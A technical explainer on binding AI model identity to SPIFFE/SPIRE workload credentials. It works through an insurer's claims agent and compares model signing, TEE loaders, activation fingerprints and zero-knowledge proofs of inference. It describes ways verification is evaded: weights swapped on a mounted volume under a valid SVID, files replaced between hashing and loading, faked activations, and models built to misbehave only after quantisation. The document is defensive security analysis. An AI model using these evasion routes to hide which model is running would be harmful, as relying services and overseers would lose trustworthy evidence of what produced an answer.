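# Combining AI model attestation with SPIFFE and enterprise workload identity

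## What workload identity proves, and what it does not say about the model

Workload identity gives each running piece of software a name that other software can check. A payroll service or an AI agent receives a short-lived cryptographic credential from a central authority and shows it to other services instead of a password or API key. Model attestation, a newer technique, produces verifiable evidence about which AI model is present or running on a machine. An enterprise can have one without the other. For example, a credential can correctly identify an inference server, the software that loads a model and uses it to answer requests, while that server runs a model nobody approved.

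The main open standard for workload identity is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Joe Beda, a founding engineer of the container scheduler Kubernetes, proposed it in 2016 so that services would not need one secret to get another. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem with a service that needs a password to reach a database. The password is kept in a vault, and the service needs another secret to open the vault. Under SPIFFE, the platform verifies a program's identity from properties it can observe, so the program needs no initial secret.

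Suppose an insurer runs an AI agent that reads incoming claims and proposes payments. The agent sends its prompts to an inference server named `spiffe://insurer.example/inference/claims`, and the insurer has approved that server to run model A. The agent needs to verify that it has reached the right server, and the insurer also needs to know that model A generated the answer.

### How SPIRE issues the server's credential

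The server's name is a SPIFFE ID. In it, `insurer.example` is the trust domain, the set of names for which one set of signing keys is authoritative, so a credential signed with another company's keys is not valid for a name in that domain. The insurer chooses the path, `/inference/claims`. Feldman and colleagues warn against packing much meaning into the path, which applies here because a longer name such as `/inference/claims/model-a` would record what an administrator intended but prove nothing about the weights. The credential that carries the name is an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document).

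SPIRE, the reference software, consists of a central server that holds the signing keys and an agent on every machine. A SPIRE agent is an ordinary background program and has nothing to do with AI agents. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the sequence, which for the insurer runs like this:

1. **The node.** When the SPIRE agent first starts, it proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it sends an identity document that Amazon signed, and the SPIRE server validates the document with Amazon. The agent then gets an SVID of its own.
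2. **The registration entry.** An administrator has already written an entry for the inference server. It holds the SPIFFE ID to issue, a parent ID that limits which machines the server may run on, and a list of selectors, the properties a process must show. The insurer's entry might require the Kubernetes namespace `inference`, the service account `claims-server` and a particular digest (cryptographic hash) of the container image. The SPIRE server sends each agent only the entries for its own machine.
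3. **Signing in advance.** The SPIRE agent generates a key pair for the entry, has the SPIRE server sign a certificate, and caches it. The credential exists before the inference server asks for it.
4. **The process.** The inference server connects to a local socket, the Workload API, and presents no credential at all. The SPIRE agent asks the operating system which process opened the connection, and plugins look up that process's properties. The Kubernetes plugin gets them from the kubelet, the program that runs containers on the machine.
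5. **The match.** Every selector in the entry must appear among the properties the plugins found. Extra properties do no harm. On a match, the inference server receives the certificate, its private key and the public keys it needs to check other workloads.

The certificate lasts an hour by default, according to CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, and the agent replaces it halfway through its life, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. The inference server therefore gets a new certificate about every thirty minutes, over a connection that clients should keep open under SPIFFE's Workload API specification. According to Feldman and colleagues, the process is checked when a workload calls the API, so a server with an open connection can receive renewals without making a new call that would trigger the check. Even a new call would collect only the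 same kinds of properties as before. CNCF TAG Security fairly describes credential delivery as resting on "continuous assessment of many attributes", but SPIRE's built-in plugins do not assess the model.

### What the other side of the connection checks

The usual SVID is an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, with the SPIFFE ID in its subject alternative name field. When the claims agent connects to the inference server, they use mutual TLS, so both present certificates, whereas in web browsing normally only the site does. Each side verifies the signature on the other's certificate against the trust domain's public keys (the trust bundle), checks the expiry time, requires proof that the other holds the matching private key, and compares the SPIFFE ID with the one it expected. Someone who copies the certificate in transit can't use it to impersonate its owner, because the private key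 is never sent.

All this assumes an end-to-end channel. If a gateway or load balancer ends the TLS connection partway, the workload can attach a JWT-SVID to its request, a signed token that carries the same SPIFFE ID. This is a bearer token, so whoever holds it can use it. SPIFFE requires an expiry time, a named audience and a secure connection, but Feldman and colleagues still consider the format fundamentally open to replay. Teleport, which has its own identity product, points out in *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* that if a token names two audiences, either recipient can pose as the sender to the other.

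SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* specification, still at the incubating stage, defines a third form that reduces this weakness. The token contains the workload's public key, and the workload must prove that it holds the private key whenever it presents the token. An X.509 certificate authenticates a channel, whereas a WIT-SVID typically authenticates a single request. SPIRE supports WIT-SVIDs only as an experimental option, off by default. Because a JWT-SVID carries more risk, its recommended lifetime is seconds to a few minutes, compared with minutes to hours for the two forms that depend on a private key.

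### Remote attestation in the stricter sense

SPIRE's documentation calls its checks of the node and the process "attestation". Hardware security uses the word more strictly, with terms defined in RFC 9334, the remote attestation architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023. The attester is the system being examined, and it produces signed measurements of its own state, called evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements a good system should produce, and signs its judgement, called the attestation result. The relying party uses that result to decide what to do. An endorser, often the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence, because otherwise the relying party would know nothing about the signing key, even if the signature was valid.

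For the insurer, the attester would be the machine hosting the inference server, and the reference value would be a digest of model A's files. The security team would run the verifier. The claims agent would be a relying party, and a payment service that acts on the agent's proposals could be another.

SPIRE fits this scheme loosely. The SPIRE agent observes the process from outside and immediately evaluates what it finds, so it both collects evidence and does much of the verifier's work. The registration entry supplies the reference values, and the SVID gives the result only as a name, without the selectors. The claims agent can therefore determine that the insurer's SPIRE installation matched some process to the entry for `/inference/claims`, but not whether that entry required a particular image digest or only a namespace.

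RFC 9334 describes two ways for the result to reach the relying party. In a *background check*, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result, much as an employer checks a job applicant's references. In the *passport* pattern, the attester first obtains a signed result from the verifier, then presents it to any relying party that requests it. An SVID is already used this way, and SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* compares it to a passport.

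The choice between a background check and a passport is mostly a tradeoff between freshness and dependence on the verifier. With a background check, the claims agent can supply a random number for the attester to include in its signed evidence, and so learn the server's state at about that moment. This requires a round trip to the verifier, and the claims process stalls whenever the verifier is down. With a passport, the claims agent checks one signature locally. But if the passport is valid for an hour and the server loads another model in minute five, the passport stays valid for another fifty-five minutes. A deployment can use passports for routine requests and a background check before a large payment.

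### Model B under model A's credential

The insurer's inference server runs from a container image that holds the serving program, and it reads the weights from a storage volume that Kubernetes mounts at `/models/claims`. Storing the weights separately is sensible because they can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and it lets one serving image work with many models. Suppose the files on the volume are then replaced with model B, either by an attacker or by an engineer who wanted a compressed version that needs less memory, and the server restarts.

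Kubernetes starts the same image under the same service account. The SPIRE agent finds that the workload has the properties the entry requires and delivers a valid SVID. Mutual TLS succeeds, the logs on both sides record the expected name, and model B answers the claims. All of this happens without a forged credential or an error in SPIRE's checks.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, printed the selectors that SPIRE collected for one Kubernetes pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. The list includes the namespace, service account, node name, pod name and owner, several labels, and the container image by both tag and digest. It has nothing on mounted volumes. (Unit 42 was after a different weakness, the theft of identities by an attacker with root access to the machine.) Whether SPIRE notices a swap therefore depends on where the weights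 sit and on what the registration entry demands:

| What changes | What SPIRE's built-in plugins can detect |
|---|---|
| A new image, with model B's weights inside it | The image digest changes. If the entry lists the digest, the server gets no SVID. |
| A new image under the old tag | The tag stays the same, so an entry that lists only the tag still matches. |
| The files on the mounted volume | Nothing. |
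| The pod's configuration, which now mounts a different volume | A label that Kubernetes computes from the pod's template changes. An entry could list it, but any other edit to the template would change it too. |
| An environment variable that names the model file | The Docker plugin can produce selectors from environment variables. It would still miss a new file under the old name. |
| The weights that the server downloads at startup, or loads on command while running | Nothing. |

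Of the arrangements here, ordinary selectors protect the model well only when the weights are inside the image. Even then, the entry must list the image's digest, and the server must load the weights that came with the image. Unit 42's sample entry lists only a namespace and a service account, so any image that runs under them would qualify, whatever weights it contained. A startup argument could also make the same program load weights from a network address without changing the digest.

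On a server like the insurer's, stronger checks on the image cover the serving program but still leave out the weights. Avirneni (2025), in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, describes tying identity closely to the service account, the image hash and facts about the host, which is good practice but has this limit. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a tool that looks up signatures for the running image's digest. The signatures can establish who signed the image, but not what the program read from disk afterwards.

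### Four questions with different answerers

"Identity" here covers at least four questions: which software is calling, for whom, on what platform, and with which model. An enterprise uses different parts of its infrastructure to answer them, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

SPIRE, or a cloud provider's equivalent, identifies only which software is running. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". They are mainly concerned with what the process will do next, but the phrase applies equally to the model's weights.

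The claims agent's SVID does not show *for whom* the agent is acting, such as a particular claims handler. Teleport counts this kind of delegation among the main things SPIFFE leaves out. An authorisation server usually supplies this information by issuing an OAuth access token that ties the request to a person or organisation and limits what the agent may do. Under IETF's *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), a draft from June, the workload presents its SVID to the authorisation server when it asks for a token. AIMS, a separate IETF draft on agent identity, also builds on existing standards.

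SPIRE partly answers *on what platform*, because its node check establishes which machine the SPIRE agent is on. Some of its plugins rely on a document signed by a cloud provider, and another relies on a certificate in the machine's security chip. These checks do not show which firmware and operating system the machine booted, or whether its owner can read the server's memory. For that, an enterprise needs measurements from the hardware and a verifier that compares them with expected values. The strongest common source of these measurements is a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program's memory in hardware and signs a measurement of the code loaded into it.

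Usually no one can prove which model was used. The insurer will have a deployment record and perhaps a model registry, but both describe what should be running. The inference server may put a model name in each response, but it fills in that field itself. Otsuka and colleagues regard a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's training data, intended use and test results, as a disclosure with no cryptographic tie to the deployed model. In *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, Coslett (2026) argues that current systems authenticate files, credentials and agents but never verify which network is computing. Coslett, whose company has patents pending in this area, has also published an experiment that measured a model substitution under valid agent credentials. The insurer's case supports the general point independently of that experiment, because every step in the case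 follows from how SPIRE works.

Otsuka and colleagues use slightly different categories. They separate the model from the agent built on it, whose identity includes its system prompt and the tools it may use, and they treat the platform as part of the workload. The distinction between model and agent matters to the insurer because a new system prompt could change how the server judges claims as much as new weights would, without changing a digest of the weights.

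## Describing the model and proving that it is the one running

An enterprise that wants proof of which model is running first has to decide which parts of the system count as the model. Suppose the insurer's model A is a language model with 70 billion parameters plus a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra matrices that the insurer trained on its past claims. The answers also depend on the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads; the inference settings, such as numerical precision and the rule for picking each next token; and the system prompt. A model digest is a hash, so changing even one bit of the parts it covers produces a new value, but changes to other parts don't affect it.

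### What goes into the digest

| The digest covers | Changes that count as a new model | Changes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Retraining, or quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) | A new adapter, tokenizer, setting or system prompt |
| Base weights and adapter | Also a retrained adapter | A new tokenizer, or a setting that turns the adapter off |
| All model files, including tokenizer and configuration | Also a corrected tokenizer, or the same weights saved in another file format | Startup options that override the configuration file |
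| All files and the inference settings | Also a new temperature or adapter scale | A new system prompt |
| All of these and the system prompt | Also any edit to the prompt's wording | Documents and tool results that arrive with a request |

A narrow definition of the model can miss a large change in its behavior. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) ran a small Qwen3 model with an adapter whose effect the server multiplies by a scale setting. At the normal scale, the output differed from the base model's in all 144 comparisons. With the scale at zero, the server still loaded the correct adapter, but the output matched the base model's in all 144. The adapter file's digest would be the same in both cases, so the insurer's server could report the right adapter without applying anything the adapter learned from past claims.

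If the definition is broad and the claims team rewords the system prompt every week, the insurer has to approve a new "model" every week. A sensible compromise is to keep a separate digest for each part and decide who may change each one. The security team might approve the weights, adapter and tokenizer, while the claims team approves prompts. The payment service could then require one exact set of weights and accept any of several prompts.

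### Model identity as a convention

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Glukhov (2026) argues that no entry in that table is the correct definition. On this view, model identity is a convention, because neither behaviour nor internal structure can determine it.

Two models behave identically if they give the same output for every input. A tester can try only finitely many inputs, however, and models that agree on all of those may differ on another. Testing can therefore reveal a difference in behaviour but can't establish that there is none. An attacker could exploit this by altering a model so that it passes every test but misbehaves on one particular input.

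Structure has the opposite problem, because an enormous number of different weight files can implement the same function. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight file but not the function. Certain rotations of the network's internal representations also leave the function unchanged. There is no mathematical reason to treat one of these files as the real model. Glukhov considers the training process as a third basis and finds that it raises the same problem, since someone still has to say when two training runs produced the same system.

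Glukhov accepts comparing and tracking models, but argues that anyone who treats two systems as the same should state the equivalence relation, meaning the rule for sameness. For example, a quantised version of a model can count as the same model under a rule that tolerates some difference in behaviour, but as a different one under a structural rule.

An attestation can meet this demand more easily than most practices because its rule is simple. A model counts as the same only if its files match byte for byte and its settings are unchanged. The symmetries that Glukhov describes show that this rule is stricter than it needs to be, since it rejects a harmlessly reordered file. For a security check, wrongly rejecting a file is usually better than wrongly accepting one, because someone can examine the rejected file and approve it.

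Under the byte-for-byte rule, the insurer must still decide whether model A's approval should cover a quantised copy. A signed record of the copy's origin helps with that decision. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) quantises the model and attests to the hashes of both versions. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's IETF draft that expired in October, proposes a record that also names the conversion tool and gives the rounding error for each layer.

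Neither record shows that the two versions behave alike. Sharif cites research in which attackers made models that looked harmless at full precision and misbehaved once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7%. The draft would have verifiers reject a copy whose errors are unusually large. That could catch tampering during the conversion, but the errors may look ordinary if an attacker has prepared the original so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour. The insurer should test the quantised version before approving it.

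### Signing the files

Once the insurer has chosen the files, a signature lets every later user check them. The main open format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Google, working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, launched the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends the format and explains the procedure:

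1. The signing tool hashes each file in the model's directory: weights, configuration, tokenizer and anything else the model needs. It can work on several files at once and split very large ones into pieces.
2. It lists every file with its hash in a manifest. It then puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same files always give the same result, and can compute one root digest that other documents use to refer to the model.
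3. The developer signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file beside the model, together with the material that others need to check it.
4. Whoever uses the model checks that the signer is someone they trust, verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares each hash with the manifest. CoSAI recommends doing this immediately before the model goes from disk into memory.

The single signature over the whole list matters because separate signatures for each file would all remain valid if someone combined the tokenizer from one release with the weights from another. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models. The signed model passes verification, then fails after one configuration file is deleted.

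With Sigstore, the default signing method, developers don't have to guard a long-lived key. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate for that identity, and a public log called Rekor records the signing event. The person verifying the model specifies which identity they expect to have signed it. OMS also accepts ordinary keys and certificates from a company's own authority, which may suit an insurer that doesn't want its internal models in a public log. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI.

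A valid signature means that a particular identity vouched for these files. CoSAI says it doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The signature also doesn't show that the files are model A, because the same developer may have signed model B too. The insurer's server must therefore compare the digest with model A's, unless the insurer signs its own manifest of the base weights, the adapter and the settings, in which case a valid signature shows that the insurer approved them.

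### Combining the parts in a tree

A Merkle tree arranges hashes so that a verifier can check one component without receiving the others. Take four components, the weights, tokenizer, adapter and settings, with hashes h₁ to h₄. With H as the hash function and ‖ for joining two values, the tree is:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)  
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)  
root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To prove that an adapter belongs to a root the verifier already trusts, the server sends the adapter along with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the adapter and uses the two supplied hashes to recompute the root. The number of supplied hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of components, so proving one component out of a million takes about twenty. When the insurer retrains the adapter, the server recomputes h₃, h₃₄ and the root without rereading the weights.

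*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) extends this from files to whole attestations. Its framework combines separate proofs about the execution environment, the hardware, the model's weights and the software libraries into one value. Adding a component does not require attesting everything else again. The paper formally defines the required properties and gives constructions for them, but reports no measurements of a working system.

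Sun and Evans sort the hashes so that the order of the components doesn't matter, so a designer who adopts their scheme should also include each component's name and role in its hash. Otherwise, swapping two components could leave the root unchanged. The root also doesn't show that its parts describe the same machine. An attacker could combine a valid hardware report from one server with a valid weight digest from another. To prevent this, whoever signs the root must have observed all the parts, or the separate proofs must share a key or a fresh random number.

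### The cost of hashing the weights

Model A's 70 billion parameters take two bytes each at 16-bit precision:

70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB  
140 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 70 seconds

Hashing speed is uncertain. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU, which implies roughly 0.5 GB/s. At that rate, model A would take almost five minutes. Hashing four files in parallel at 2 GB/s each would take about 18 seconds, provided the storage can deliver 8 GB/s. A 4-bit version of the model is only 35 GB, so hashing it at 2 GB/s would also take about 18 seconds, without parallelism.

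Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose hashing on the GPU. They put GPU memory bandwidth at 1 TB/s or more, ten times that of a CPU, so just reading model A would take about 0.14 seconds. Their prototype can speed up the hashing on existing hardware, but tying the GPU's result to a hardware attestation depends on Intel TDX Connect, a link between protected virtual machines and accelerators that they treated as a future capability.

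A hash that takes seventy seconds is tolerable when a server starts but far too slow for every request, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base weights and adapter once at startup and reuses the digest for every answer. The design is reasonable, but it relies on the weights staying unchanged after they are hashed.

### Why a signed file does not prove what is running

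Li and colleagues tested what happens when the weights change after the check. Their program hashed the weight file and found it correct. In one variant, the inference library then opened the file again by its path. When the researchers replaced the file between the check and the second opening, all 180 outputs changed. In the other variant, the program gave the library the same bytes it had hashed, and all 180 outputs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the file before the check, both variants rejected it.

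A read-only disk image also closed the gap, so a designer can either stop the file from changing or make sure the library uses the bytes that passed the check. The insurer's server loads from a writable volume, so it needs the second approach. Spoczynski and Melara describe a similar gap between processors, where the CPU checks the weights and an attacker with access to GPU memory or the CPU-GPU connection alters them before the GPU uses them.

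Even with a perfect loader, the claims agent is on another machine and can't observe the check. Someone who controls the inference server could delete the check, or run it on model A and then start model B. The agent needs evidence that this person can't simply fabricate. That evidence can come from hardware, from the numbers the network computes, or from a cryptographic proof.

### A TEE whose loader checks the weights

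The measurement that a TEE signs is a hash of its initial code and configuration, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. It normally covers the program that loads the model and not the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a generic loader that works with many models, so models A and B would both appear under the same measurement. The loader has to supply the missing fact. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source inference server that hashes the weights it loads and puts the digest into the hardware's evidence. For the insurer, the sequence would be:

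1. The hardware measures the loader as the TEE starts.
2. The loader reads the model files into protected memory, hashes them, and builds the model from those same bytes.
3. The verifier sends a random number.
4. The loader hashes together the random number, the model digest and the public key of its TLS connection, and writes the result into a field of the report that software may fill. On Intel TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines, this field holds 64 bytes.
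5. The hardware signs the field together with the loader's measurement.
6. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the approved build of the loader, recomputes the hash in the field, and compares the model digest with model A's.

Including the TLS key in the report shows that the connection ends inside the TEE that produced the report. Li and colleagues bind their connections this way, and their verifier rejected all 18 reports in which they had altered the context, such as the random number or the key. It also rejected a modified server program that still reported its old name.

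The hardware attests to the loader, and the loader attests to the weights. The digest is therefore only as trustworthy as the loader's code, which the insurer or someone it trusts must read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source and check that they get identical programs. The insurer must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier.

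A strict policy can block a service even when attestation works correctly. Li and colleagues used a cloud machine that reported out-of-date platform software, and their strict policy rejected all six reports they tested it on. To run the experiment, they had to write a policy that accepted this status. An enterprise that rents its hardware may also have to choose between a weaker policy and no service.

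#### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

While Model A is running, its weights are in GPU memory, which the CPU's TEE does not protect. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE and signed report. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU, and sends them over a protected channel. The CPU's report identifies the loader, and the GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode.

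The verifier also needs to know that the loader is using the GPU that produced the report. Otherwise someone could attach a report from a protected GPU while running the model on an unprotected one. To link itself to the GPU, the measured loader can request the GPU's report over the protected channel, using the verifier's random number, and include a hash of that report in the CPU's evidence. The loader should send the weights only after the GPU's report has passed.

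If an accelerator has no TEE, the operator can restrict access so that only the CPU's TEE can use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight", because the data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted. Their analysis also excludes the links between accelerators. Those links matter for model A, since its 140 GB of weights won't fit on one 80 GB H100.

#### What it costs and what it misses

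Li and colleagues' service took 0.94% longer per request than direct inference. Both ran inside the same TEE, so the figure covers the networking and scheduling around the model but excludes the TEE's own overhead. The test used a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a CPU, so an enterprise running a 70-billion-parameter model on several GPUs should measure its own overhead and add the time to hash the weights at each start.

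A TEE doesn't detect substitutions in parts that the digest doesn't cover, such as the adapter scale, or changes made after the hash is computed, such as when an attacker exploits a bug in the loader to overwrite the weights in memory. A loader that accepts commands to switch models must either produce new evidence after each switch or refuse the command, as the service from Li and colleagues does once its model is ready. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other threats as out of scope, including a malicious program image from the model's provider, a compromised administrator of the attestation service, side channels and physical attacks.

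NVIDIA's design also encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a workload that passes attestation. This protects model A from theft and shows that an approved loader was able to decrypt it. It doesn't show that model A produced a given answer, unless the loader's code prevents it from running any other model.

### Measuring activations and output probabilities

As a network processes text, each layer produces activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer. Model B's activations for a text will differ from model A's, so a verifier with its own copy of model A can run the same text through it and compare the activations. This needs no special hardware, but the match is never exact. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that floating-point results vary with the GPU code, the batch size and the order of additions, so the verifier has to set a tolerance.

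*DiFR* (2025) compresses the activations into a short fingerprint, which for some tests adds less than one byte per token. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, it detected 4-bit quantisation within about four tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the attention cache in 8 bits, took 16 to 20 tokens. Because the method needs so few tokens, the main burden is that the verifier must hold the weights and rerun the model on every text it checks.

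Output probabilities, the model's estimates for each possible next token, can serve the same purpose. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compared them with those of a full-precision reference. Honest 16-bit inference stayed close to the reference. Large differences were several orders of magnitude more common with 8-bit quantisation, and more common still with a different model. The series of papers behind *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* also uses patterns in these probabilities to verify an endpoint. A customer without the weights can attempt weaker versions of these tests on a hosted model.

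What counts as the same model depends on what is measured, a practical example of Glukhov's point. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that scores from a classifier test which model is serving, whereas likelihoods test the exact serving configuration. An insurer that would accept a new GPU driver but not a new model would want the classifier.

Occasional substitution is much harder to catch. In the same paper, an intermediary replaced each turn of a conversation with some fixed probability. After eight turns, the test detected full substitution every time, substitution of half the turns about 78% of the time, and substitution of a quarter only about 35% of the time. It also wrongly flagged between 1% and 11% of honest sessions. Someone who sent a quarter of the insurer's claims to a cheaper model would probably get through an eight-turn check.

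Activation checks also have a weakness that more samples won't fix. A dishonest server could generate its answer with model B, run model A once over the finished text, and report model A's activations, which would match because model A did process the text. The verifier must therefore also check that model A would plausibly have chosen those tokens, which requires the full input, including the system prompt. Even then, a small change to the weights that alters behaviour only on rare inputs may stay within the tolerance.

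A TEE can measure a model that is too big to run inside it. *AttestLLM* (2025) does this for models on users' own devices. The model runs outside the TEE, which checks the activations of randomly chosen layers for a watermark that the owner embedded beforehand. An attacker can't predict which layers the TEE will check. The method again requires trust in the hardware, and it detects a substitution only if the change disturbs the watermark in a layer that the TEE checks.

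### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the relying party doesn't have to trust the server's hardware or its operator. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them much as a digest does. For each request, it then produces a proof that running those weights on the prompt gives the output. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about them, it is a zero-knowledge proof. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes of the values that pass between layers. Its verifier also compares the weight commitment with the model's announced identity.

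Proving time has depended heavily on the system. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on 32 CPU threads. Solberg's Sable proves a full run of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference.

If the insurer used such a model to handle 10,000 claims of that length, the proofs for each day's claims would cost about $640 and keep eleven GPUs busy around the clock. That may be worth paying for large claims. But the payment service would have to wait a minute and a half for each proof or pay the claim before checking it.

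Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Each proof is about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core. Solberg describes FlashProve, a concurrent system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the token at the end of a 1,024-token window. The system doesn't check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short.

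Sable and FlashProve both prove a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, so the definition of the model matters here too. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the usual 16-bit model on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The insurer would have to run the integer version in production and approve it as a separate model.

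*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The server commits to all of its activations in a Merkle tree, then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, needed 388 seconds for a full proof. The faster method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and the check can miss a small change outside the sampled path.

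Even a full proof covers only its own request. A server could produce proofs for the claims that the payment service checks and use model B for all the others. The proof also doesn't establish that the commitment belongs to the approved model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment if its weights are published. If they aren't, somebody has to sign a statement that links the commitment to the model, and the insurer has to trust the signer.

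The table sets out the separate claims that an enterprise can combine.

| Claim | Who signs it | Time of check | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the files the developer released | The developer | Before loading | Which model the server loads afterwards |
| This quantised file came from that original | The TEE or the organisation that converted it | When someone approves the file | Behaviour that appears only after rounding |
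| The approved loader is running | The CPU's attestation key | At startup or on request | Which weights it loaded |
| The loader read files with this digest | The CPU's attestation key, over a value from the loader | When the loader hashes the files, with a fresh signature on request | Loader bugs, later changes in memory, settings outside the digest |
| The GPU is genuine and in protected mode | The GPU's attestation key | Before the weights reach the GPU | Which weights it receives, and links to other GPUs |
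| The activations or probabilities match the reference model | The auditor, if anyone | During or after sampled requests | Requests outside the sample, and changes within the tolerance |
| The committed weights produced this output | Nobody, since anyone can check the proof | After each proved request | Requests without a proof, and whether the commitment is to the approved model |

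## Making the workload's credential depend on the model

Once the insurer can measure which model its inference server has loaded, it has to decide what the measurement should affect. It could put the model digest into the SPIFFE ID, so that every model gets its own name. It could keep the name `/inference/claims` and have the issuer grant an SVID only if the server has loaded an approved model. Or it could leave SPIRE unchanged and have the server separately prove which model it has loaded to any service that requests proof.

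A digest in the name proves which model was loaded only if the issuer checks the model first, and the stable-name design needs the same check. Putting the digest in the name only adds the ability for every service that receives the certificate to read which model the server had loaded.

### Replacing model A with A.1

Suppose the insurer retrains the adapter on this year's claims and calls the result model A.1. Model A's digest begins with `9f3c` and A.1's with `b27e`.

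| | Digest in the SPIFFE ID | Stable ID, SVID only for an approved model | Ordinary SVID, model attested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `/inference/claims/9f3c` becomes `/inference/claims/b27e` | `/inference/claims` throughout | `/inference/claims` throughout |
| Access rules | Every rule that lists the old name needs the new one | Services keep their rules, and the security team adds a registration entry for A.1 | Rules about the name stay, but services that check the model must accept `b27e` |
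| Logs | The SPIFFE ID shows which model answered | The same name appears before and after | The model appears if the service logs the attestation result |
| Certificates | A.1 gets a certificate in a new name, and A's last one works until it expires | A.1 gets a certificate in the old name, and A's last one works until it expires | SPIRE renews on its usual schedule, whatever the model |
| A restart with unapproved model B | No new SVID | No new SVID | SPIRE issues the SVID, and only services that check the model refuse the server |

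If nine services list the inference server in their rules, putting the digest in its name means eighteen edits for one retrained adapter: nine to admit the new name before the rollout and nine to remove the old one afterwards. Sooner or later someone will write a rule for `/inference/claims/*` instead. That rule accepts every model, so the digest still appears in the logs but no longer restricts access. The name also discloses the digest to everyone who connects, which may matter if that includes an outside partner.

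With a stable name, both models can run during the changeover. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, each registration entry has its own entry ID, but several entries may specify the same SPIFFE ID. The insurer can therefore keep the entry for A, add one for A.1, and delete A's entry when the rollout is over. Until then, nobody can tell from the SPIFFE ID which model proposed a payment. The SPIRE agent gets a separate certificate for each entry, so an investigator can still trace a payment to the model's digest if the insurer records which serial numbers belong to which entry and the services log the serial numbers too.

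### The case for a name that stays the same

*Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Birkholz, 2025) starts from the premise that workloads in protected hardware need stable identifiers to communicate with the outside world, and gives an AI model as an example of such a workload. This IETF draft is part of the Trustworthy Workload Identity effort at the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. It expired in April 2026 with little written beyond its introduction.

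*Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026), a fuller draft, gives practical reasons. The service at the other end may be a third-party container, or a program that can't be changed without an authority's review. It may belong to another department with other priorities. The draft's extreme example is an ancient COBOL program. If attestation requires all of these to change, many enterprises won't adopt it.

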